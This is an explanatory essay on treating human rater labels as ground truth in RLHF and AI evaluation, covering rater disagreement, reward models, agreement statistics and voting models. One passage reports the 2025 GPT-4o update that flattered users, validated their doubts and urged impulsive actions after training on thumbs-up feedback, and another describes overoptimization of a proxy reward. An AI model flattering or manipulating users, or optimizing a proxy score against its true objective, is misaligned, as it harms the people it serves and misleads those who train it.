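# Treating human judgment as ground truth when people judge inconsistently

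## What human labels are used for, and what they are assumed to measure

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to judge what the assistants write. A person reads a request and two replies and marks the better one, or scores a single reply from 1 to 7, or ticks a box if the reply gives harmful advice. Each recorded judgment is a label, and the person who gives it is a rater (many papers write "annotator"). Developers train systems on labels, then collect more labels to check whether the training worked. In both cases they treat the labels as ground truth, scoring outputs and predictions against them as if the labels were correct. But raters often give different labels to the same reply, and one rater may give different labels on different days, so it is unclear what the labels measure.

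A short request shows the difficulty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, reprint it from HelpSteer2, a public collection of requests and rated replies: "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program, and a PostgreSQL server sits idle until someone types a query. One reply is a speech in character, in which the server introduces itself as robust and scalable. The other is an agreement to pretend, followed by the program's command prompt and the words "Now what?" Suppose that three raters compare these replies, and that two pick the command prompt and one picks the speech. (The request and the replies are real; the three raters are hypothetical.)

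Judging whether the majority got it right requires a true objective, something the system is supposed to achieve apart from any measurement of it. Here the objective could be any of four things. It could be what the asker wanted, but the raters have no way to ask. A person practising queries wanted the command prompt, while a person writing a sketch about talking computers wanted the speech. It could also be what the raters prefer, on which they split two to one. The rating instructions might also define it, and a rule that confusing requests deserve a clarifying question would more or less favour "Now what?" Finally, it could be what is best for the person, which may be neither reply. A learner would perhaps gain most from directions for installing the real program, which is free.

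Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and moral values. The story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, shows how instructions can differ from the other five. However, Gabriel mostly considers one person with one system, so the person who asks is also the person whose preferences count. Labelling adds a rater, who did not write the request and will never use the reply.

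A single set of instructions for raters can mix several of these objectives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In its evaluation guidelines, OpenAI told raters to look for outputs that follow the user's intention. It also told them to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, regardless of what a given user wanted. For borderline cases, it gave them a third test: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

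People can approve of responses that don't benefit them, even when they are rating answers to their own questions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had been using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

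### From labels to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, an earlier language model, and first trained it to imitate replies that raters had written. Then about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled only once, by whichever contractor received them. If one of the three hypothetical raters, picked at random, had supplied the only label for the PostgreSQL pair, that label would have favoured the speech one time in three, and nobody would have known that the raters disagreed.

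The comparisons go into a reward model, a language model whose final layer the developers replace so that it produces a single number, a score for a reply to a given prompt. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the command prompt scores 1.69 and the speech scores 1.00, the difference is 0.69, exp(−0.69) is 0.50, and the probability that a rater prefers the command prompt is 1/1.50, or two in three. Scores of 101.69 and 101.00 would give the same probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only the differences between scores.

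Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If three labels split two to one and are entered separately, the best-fitting score difference is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. But many developers take a majority vote first, which records the pair as a plain win for the command prompt, and nothing in that pair then stops the fitted difference from growing. Even when all three labels are kept, the split could mean that each rater picks the command prompt two times in three, or that two raters in three pick it every time. Liu and colleagues note that the formula, in its standard use, treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism.

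The next step changes the language model itself, which researchers at this stage call the policy: a rule that gives every possible reply a probability. The policy generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward replies that score well. No rater needs to look at these replies. What the developers maximize is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

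where the divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, to give it its name) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy reward, and optimizing it too far can make the system worse by the true objective while the score still rises, which is overoptimization.

Liu and colleagues also give the exact solution to this problem. At the optimum, the odds between two replies are their odds under the starting model multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/τ). With a score difference of 0.69 and τ at 0.1, the multiplier is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If the two PostgreSQL replies began with equal odds, the policy would produce the speech about once for every thousand command prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used an even weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.02. A real training run only approximates the exact solution,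 but optimization can turn a two-to-one split into near-unanimity even when the reward model records the split accurately. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, but it uses the same formula and penalty.

Human labels are also used in evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and the raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Such a test can show that a system has failed to learn what raters like, but it is much less likely to reveal a mistake that the raters share. If most raters misread a certain sort of request, the reward model learns the misreading, the policy follows it, and the evaluators approve. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater may misjudge what a user intended. They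 also changed the standard, having raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The term "ground truth" suggests more certainty than human labels provide. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, trace it to remote sensing, where it meant a measurement taken on the ground rather than a reading of an image taken from far above. To show how labeling choices come to be treated as truth, they cite a widely used mushroom dataset with two classes, edible and poisonous. The dataset labels mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and no longer shows which ones those were. A classifier that labels one of them edible is therefore marked wrong, even if the mushroom is safe to eat.

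Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check an answer mechanically. For open-ended work, many have turned to rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies to each reply. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision where no mechanical check exists. Developers still use human raters, however. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it trains toward the values in a written constitution, and also reports that crowd workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

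### What the procedure takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find three assumptions built into this procedure:

1. Each rater has a preference about the reply.
2. The labelling task captures that preference.
3. When raters disagree, aggregating their labels recovers the true signal.

In the PostgreSQL case, the first assumption means that the lone dissenter really favoured the speech, and did not just click something because the form required it. The second can fail even for a rater with firm preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These raters would be answering three different questions. The third assumption is that disagreement is error that cancels out as labels accumulate.

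Ghafouri and colleagues expect the three assumptions to hold roughly when raters share an understanding of the criterion, have stable attitudes and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one meet those conditions. But even if all three assumptions hold, the system could still miss its objective, because aggregation would recover the raters' preference, which may not match the asker's intent, the written rules or what is good for the asker.

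Labels can differ for reasons that need different remedies. A noisy label differs from the label that the rater would consider correct or that the standard requires. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same reply 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The reply only repeated the user's prompt word for word. A score of 1 is plainly right, and the 47 suggests the rater was not reading carefully.

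When a task is underspecified, even careful raters can judge replies against different interpretations of the request. Zhang and colleagues put the PostgreSQL prompt in this category. Rater-dependent labels differ because raters' tastes or values differ, even though the request is clear and everyone is paying attention. One user in the data that Zhang and colleagues studied asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. More careful rating would not settle whether the reply that opens in a "mumbling pot" is better than the one that opens in a "kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing".

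Other researchers classify disagreement in similar ways. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adopts an older scheme with three sources: ambiguous input, unclear guidelines and differences between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) has a comparable scheme but warns that the sources interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by group identity, in which case both the wording and the raters contribute to the disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses only two categories, signal and noise, and defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. That definition is usable only where an item has a true label. A vote alone also doesn't show why the rater cast it. The single vote for the speech could come from a misclick, a different reading of the request, or a fondness for speeches, and it would look the same in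 the data.

### Five views of the true objective

Researchers who agree on all of the above still disagree about what the labels are evidence of. Some hold that each item has one right answer, which raters report with error. Perspectivists hold that raters who disagree can each be correct from their own standpoint, and that datasets should keep their differing labels. Others hold that a written standard, or a judge better placed than the ordinary rater, determines the right answer, even if most raters prefer a different one. Another group defines the target as the judgments of some set of people, combined by some rule. Others, including Ghafouri and colleagues, argue that on many questions people have no settled preference to measure until someone asks.

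People who hold the one-right-answer view can keep all three assumptions and treat their failures as faults to repair. Those who think preferences are often unsettled deny the first assumption, that each rater has a preference, and doubt the second, since a task cannot capture a preference that does not exist. Those who appeal to a written standard or a better-placed judge object to the second because a task that asks raters what they like captures the wrong thing, however precisely it does so. Perspectivists deny the third because merging two correct labels discards at least one of them. People who hold the combined-judgment view also object to the third, because they think aggregation creates the objective rather than recovering it, and that a different group or voting rule would have created a different one.

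## How much raters disagree about AI outputs, and over what

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. This raw agreement can be high even if neither rater has read the items. If two people each mark 95% of replies "safe" at random, they will agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

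Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of replies. Both choose A on 40 pairs and both choose B on 30. On 20 pairs the first rater chooses A and the second chooses B, and on the remaining 10 the first chooses B and the second chooses A. Raw agreement is 0.70. The first rater chose A 60 times and the second chose it 50 times, so by chance they would both choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the pairs and both choose B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the raters' agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

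A kappa of 0 means that raters agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative kappa means they agree less often than that. Researchers who work with language data commonly treat 0.6 to 0.8 as good enough (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023, *Common Law Annotations*). The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas, depending on how evenly the raters spread their labels. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models sorted grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, but all three labeled most of the criteria normative, so they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. Their kappa was therefore 0.43, barely higher than in the example above.

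Weighted kappa penalizes a small disagreement, such as "slightly better" against "much better", less than opposite verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales, whereas Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time.

### Disagreement in preference datasets

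In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four crowd workers compare each of 500 pairs of replies, then checked the fourth worker's choice against the majority of the other three. The choices matched 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side called a tie. Earlier work had reported about 60%.

Zhang and colleagues studied two larger collections in more detail. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four raters compared each pair and either called it a tie or chose one reply as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters, who scored each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness instead of comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

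A pair of replies counted as "diverging" if raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had fewer diverging pairs but more strong disagreements. In 15% of its pairs, compared with 11% in MultiPref, each reply was significantly preferred by at least one rater. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who train on it get data that understates how much the raters disagreed.

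A dataset can have a high share of diverging pairs even if each rater rarely dissents. Suppose each of four raters independently picks the more popular reply 90% of the time. Any two of them agree on 82% of pairs, but all four agree on only 66%, so about a third of pairs have at least one dissenter.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

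| Class | What raters split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
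| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. Raters also disagree about how complex a reply should be when they imagine different readers, as when someone who has only overheard the phrase "Schrodinger's cat" asks what it means. Safety produced disagreement only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests. One prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and the raters compared a reply that lists some with one that rejects the premise.

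Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error, so they argue for reward models that predict a spread of scores. By their count, factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influence more than 75% of disagreements.

The table shows that raters had sensible reasons to disagree in most cases, but it cannot show that they acted on those reasons. The "errors" row counts mistakes in the replies, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, not mistakes by the raters. The text of the replies cannot reveal whether someone skimmed them and clicked at random. And since almost any two replies differ in length or layout, a reader looking for a cause of disagreement will usually find one.

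Assigning the causes also required judgment. Three team members who had helped devise the scheme independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. When their full lists of causes had to match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

### Agreement among experts

Professionals agree more than crowd workers on some tasks. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work, OpenAI asked experts to compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. That is eight percentage points more than Bansal's crowd workers, though the tasks and scoring differ too much for a strict comparison.

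Rubrics break the judgment into smaller questions. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and finance professionals write criteria for 1,100 questions from their fields. Each criterion had to be true or false, and most readers should agree on whether a reply meets it. Pairs of experts then checked replies from two AI models on 101 of the tasks, with a kappa of 0.589. In a separate review, experts endorsed the criteria 93.9% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything will produce a high one, so it doesn't show that experts agree more about standards than about applying them.

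The largest body of medical judgments comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. It includes 60,896 labels by physicians on whether a reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had only two physicians. Because 77% of all labels were "met", two physicians labelling at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement of roughly 78% therefore gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.37.

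A few unusually harsh or careless physicians do not explain the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, and differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret that remainder as a mix of case-by-case differences between physicians and momentary inconsistency. But their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't. The physicians may have agreed entirely about those differences.

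They also compared two kinds of uncertainty. Other physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or were ambiguously phrased, and which raised questions that medicine has not settled. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while unsettled medical questions had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). So the physicians disagreed more when they had to guess at the patient's situation, much as the PostgreSQL raters had to guess at the user's purpose. Still, these information gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

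Doctors also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, falling to 48% on borderline cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not yet cancer).

The lowest agreement figure comes from *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), in which 16 practising managers scored ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average across all 120 pairs of managers was 0.158. However, the managers' average score was 4.58. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, a one-point difference can reshuffle the order, so managers who all thought the decisions were good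 could still have produced a correlation near zero. Three management academics also looked for ambiguities that the researchers had planted in the business scenarios, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.731.

Raters can often disagree on single items and still produce a clear overall result. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked machine-learning experts to compare research plans written by a language model before and after further training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes allotted to each judgment. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments, but all three agreed on only 33 goals, favouring the trained model on 31 of them.

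Suppose instead that each expert had picked the trained model's plan with a probability of 0.7, whatever the goal. All three would have agreed on about 37 goals in 100, since 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. The experts agreed no more often than that, although tied scores may account for some of the shortfall. Their votes are good evidence that the training helped on average, but they don't reliably show which goals it helped with.

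Raters can agree almost perfectly when the criteria leave little to judge. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind test in which AI agents produce reports, spreadsheets and slides from drawings, charts and scans. Each criterion states the value, tolerance or property the work should have. Three experts independently marked the work on 50 tasks, and any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The team had kept only the more heavily weighted criteria and trimmed redundant passing checks, so the figure applies to a selection of criteria suited to factual checking.

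Experts also differ in what they choose to check. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports on experts who independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases from the same reference solutions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria in length. With a gap of about a third, the experts can't all have been checking the same things, though the counts don't measure how much the contents differed.

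### What raises or lowers the figures

Whether raters score replies or compare them affects which reply they favour. Bansal and colleagues had 13 workers score replies from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same replies in pairs. They converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4. The two methods gave the same result on only 41% of pairs. On 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and on 14% they favoured opposite replies. Some of this mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers used the two methods.

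The format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 replies. When human evaluators compared replies, the comparison-trained system improved on the baseline's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained system by 5.3. When the evaluators scored replies instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, which put the score-trained system slightly ahead.

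Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same group of raters both score and compare replies to 720 prompts. They recruited the 33 raters through a graduate computer science course and assigned two to each item. Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but the sets of strongly disputed items overlapped by only about a quarter. Individual raters gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, though some of this may be day-to-day inconsistency because they did the two tasks at different times. These results suggest that disagreement over a reply depends partly on whether raters are scoring or comparing, and not just on the reply itself.

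An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted ties, which can change the figure by more than 20 points. In the same study, raters comparing replies gave identical answers 59% of the time. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, agreement rises to 81%. For preferences derived from scores, agreement rises from 54% to 86%.

Discarding difficult items has a similar effect. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the most disputed comparisons, about 13% of the total, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They call the result a high-quality dataset, but the improvement is partly circular because they removed items for having low agreement and then measured agreement on the rest. A developer who does this gets labels that are easier to learn from but no information about how to handle the requests that divided people.

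Even without any filtering, pairs with an obvious winner produce more agreement than close ones. In Bansal's data, replies differed by an average of 1.58 points when scores and comparisons picked the same winner, and by 1.28 when they picked opposite winners. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. Some of that pattern follows automatically from using the physicians' labels to measure how good a reply was, but a weaker version remained when they left out the label they were trying to predict. A test set that compares a strong model with a weak one will therefore make its raters look more reliable than one that compares two similar models.

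Stricter procedures help too, especially where there are facts to check. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code, and they discarded pairs when a rater could not tell which reply was better. When people later relabelled the remaining pairs without AI tools, they matched the verified labels on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. Language models guided by similar human-labelled examples matched 93% and 84%, perhaps partly because the people who made the verified labels had also used language models. But the unaided raters' mismatches on objective questions suggest that some disagreement is error that better checking can remove.

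### Why high agreement does not show validity

A set of labels is valid if it captures what the researchers meant to measure. Raters can agree closely and still produce invalid labels, because they may have learned to apply the same questionable rule. To test how easily this happens, Lee and colleagues had six pairs of researchers each write their own guidelines for rating chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The pairs worked separately but started from the same one-sentence definitions.

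In two of the pairs, both partners rated the same 50 replies, discussed their differences over video, and rated the replies again until their average kappa reached 0.7. Agreement dropped when they moved on to new replies, but further discussion restored it, and both pairs passed the threshold. The other four pairs also discussed their ratings but received new replies each time, and none reached 0.7.

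By the usual standard, the first two pairs had produced reliable guidelines. Yet members of different pairs agreed less than partners did on all three qualities, and the recorded discussions show why. One of the first two pairs took information content to mean how specific a reply was, while the other counted sentences and checked the facts. Among the remaining pairs, two judged humanlikeness without looking at the conversation, so a reply that copied an earlier line word for word could score well. Two others gave such a reply a low score. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, in which each country builds up its own precedents for awkward cases.

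Much of the agreement also failed to carry over to other people. Lee and colleagues gave each pair's written guidelines to crowd workers who had agreed well with the researchers in a trial. Kappa for information content was 0.09 among workers using the first pair's guidelines and 0.20 among those using the second pair's. Kappa for appropriateness was higher, at 0.37 and 0.58, and the separate pairs of researchers had also agreed with one another most closely on that quality. Perhaps the partners had settled many cases in conversation without writing down their reasoning.

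Whole groups of raters can also disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of text summaries in which crowd workers agreed reasonably well among themselves and experts agreed well, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. At most one group was measuring what the study intended, and it was impossible to tell which from the agreement within each group. Agreement among AI judges calls for the same caution. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tend to agree with one another more than human raters do, and they suspect that shared bias is the reason.

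## The view that there is one right answer and raters are noisy

Some labels are plainly right or wrong. In PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on chatbots, someone asked who the South African president was. Liu and colleagues reprint two of the replies. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had already left office, and the other named his successor, Cyril Ramaphosa. The rater preferred the second reply. A rater who preferred the first would have been making a mistake, not offering a second valid perspective, and a few more raters would probably have outvoted them.

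On the one-right-answer view, each item has a correct label, raters report it with some error, and enough independent ratings recover it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) reports that this assumption has long dominated machine learning, including its standard textbooks, and that researchers who make it usually treat disagreement as error to be minimized or corrected. Reward modelling rests on a similar idea. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as a hidden quantity that developers infer from noisy comparisons. On this view, when three raters split two to one over the PostgreSQL replies, one reply is better and at least one rater got it wrong.

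Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the view a precise form, borrowed from survey research. A person who watched three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next, and statisticians treat each answer as the true value plus error. For labels, the error has three parts:

label = true value + item error + rater error + momentary error

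In one illustration, two raters mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. The claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures shows rater error, because a rater with medical expertise marks it correctly every time and the other rater marks it wrongly every time. Momentary error occurs when a rater knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but marks that claim false on a bad day. Item error affects every rater. Both repeatedly mark "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as unverifiable, although the correct label is false. Collecting more labels cancels momentary error, and also rater error if the panel is varied enough, but it does not reduce item error.

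### Moral questions

Some labels record moral judgments, such as whether a reply encourages cruelty. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that realists treat moral disputes as conflicts of belief. If Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, one of them is mistaken, just as one of them would be if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. On this view, a moral question can have a right answer even when raters disagree about it.

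Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives slavery as an example of a disagreement that doesn't imply there is no truth of the matter. The ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and people now think it is not, but the Greeks may have been wrong. Enoch also notes that realists claim only that *some* moral truths are objective. A realist can therefore think there is a right answer about slavery and none about which "Jabberwocky" recipe is better.

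Enoch takes more seriously the argument that if there were moral facts to discover, people might be expected to agree more than they do, so perhaps moral opinions just reflect different ways of life. Realists reply that people disagree because they are often wrong about non-moral facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, and because they are prejudiced, self-interested or haven't thought hard enough. If so, better-informed and more careful raters should disagree less. Realists mostly accept that the most troublesome disagreements for them are those that would survive ideal conditions, but nobody has established how many there are, and no rater works in ideal conditions.

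### What a majority vote can recover

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Condorcet concluded that, under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

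The same assumptions allow researchers to estimate accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. If each rater is right with probability p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, slightly more than the 71% among OpenAI's professional experts. If each independently picks the right answer with probability p, then p is about 0.84, assuming they do better than chance (otherwise it is about 0.16). A majority of three such raters is right about 93% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. Raters who disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons can therefore produce labels that are nearly all correct. However, 73% agreement could also come from people with stable but different tastes, in which case p doesn't measure accuracy.

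These figures are averages over all items, and some votes deserve much more trust than others. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, discusses a formula of Condorcet's in which the chance that a majority is right depends on each voter's competence and the margin in votes, not on the size of the group. If the two replies were equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a three-to-nothing vote by raters with p = 0.84 is right more than 99% of the time. A vote of two to one, or of 51 to 50, is right 84% of the time, the same as a single rater, because opposing votes cancel and leave a margin of one. Even someone sure that one PostgreSQL reply is better should therefore be only 84% confident that the better one is the command prompt.

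Adding raters can also make the majority vote less accurate if the new raters are less accurate. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, and a developer adds two raters who are right 70% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 89% of the time, since the two weaker raters sometimes outvote the expert. The developer could give the expert's vote more weight, but would need to know who the expert is.

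### Estimating each rater's errors

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate raters' accuracy from the labels themselves. It deals with patient records, in which several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The model assumes that each item belongs to a hidden true category, or latent class. It also gives each rater a table of error rates, usually called a confusion matrix, which lists how often the rater gives each label to items of each true category.

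Anyone who knew the true categories could count each rater's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the probable categories. Since researchers know neither, they alternate between the two:

1. Make a provisional guess at each item's category, for example from the share of votes for each label.
2. Treat that guess as correct, and estimate how common each category is and how often each rater makes each kind of error.
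3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each category for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example of step 3 in which the model overrules the majority. Their two categories have no names, but suppose that 20% of replies are harmful and 80% are safe. Three raters have these error rates:

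| Rater | Marks a harmful reply "harmful" | Marks a safe reply "harmful" | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Safe |

If the reply is harmful, the chance of this pattern is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of replies that are harmful gives 0.00975. For a safe reply, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability that the reply is harmful is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), about 0.11, even though two of the three raters marked it harmful. This is only partly because harmful replies are rare. If half of all replies were harmful, the probability would still be just 0.34, because A and B raise so many false alarms.

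The method automatically discounts careless raters. If someone marks 90% of replies "harmful" whether or not they are, that person's labels cancel out of the calculation. A rater with a consistent bias can still be useful because the model corrects for the bias, and a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. But if too many raters are consistently wrong, the model cannot identify the correct labels.

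Passonneau and Carpenter tested the approach on a task where raters choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They collected up to 25 crowd labels per sentence for 45 words. For most sentences, the model assigned high probability to one sense, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. That certainty is justified only if the model's assumptions hold, including that raters' errors are independent once the true category is fixed.

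They also warn that low chance-corrected agreement doesn't prove the labels are bad. Suppose 95% of items belong to one category and two raters are each right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of items, but their kappa is only 0.25. The low kappas in preference data could therefore come from fairly accurate raters, at least where one label is much more common than the other.

### The human ceiling

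On the one-right-answer view, a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is not the limit on model performance that developers often take it to be. When raters are each right 84% of the time, two of them agree on 73% of items, because both make errors. A perfect model agrees with any one of them on 84% of items, because only the rater makes mistakes. Even a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a rater on 77% of items.

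Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out the limits for essay grades. The calculation starts from reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between essays rather than from rater error. If one rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If any two raters' scores have a correlation of r, a perfect scorer has a correlation of √R with the panel's average, where R is the reliability of that average. A scorer as noisy as one human has a correlation of √(rR). For a panel of two raters with r = 0.5, R is 0.67, so the perfect scorer's correlation is 0.82 and the noisy scorer's is 0.58. Both are higher than the 0.50 correlation between the two raters.

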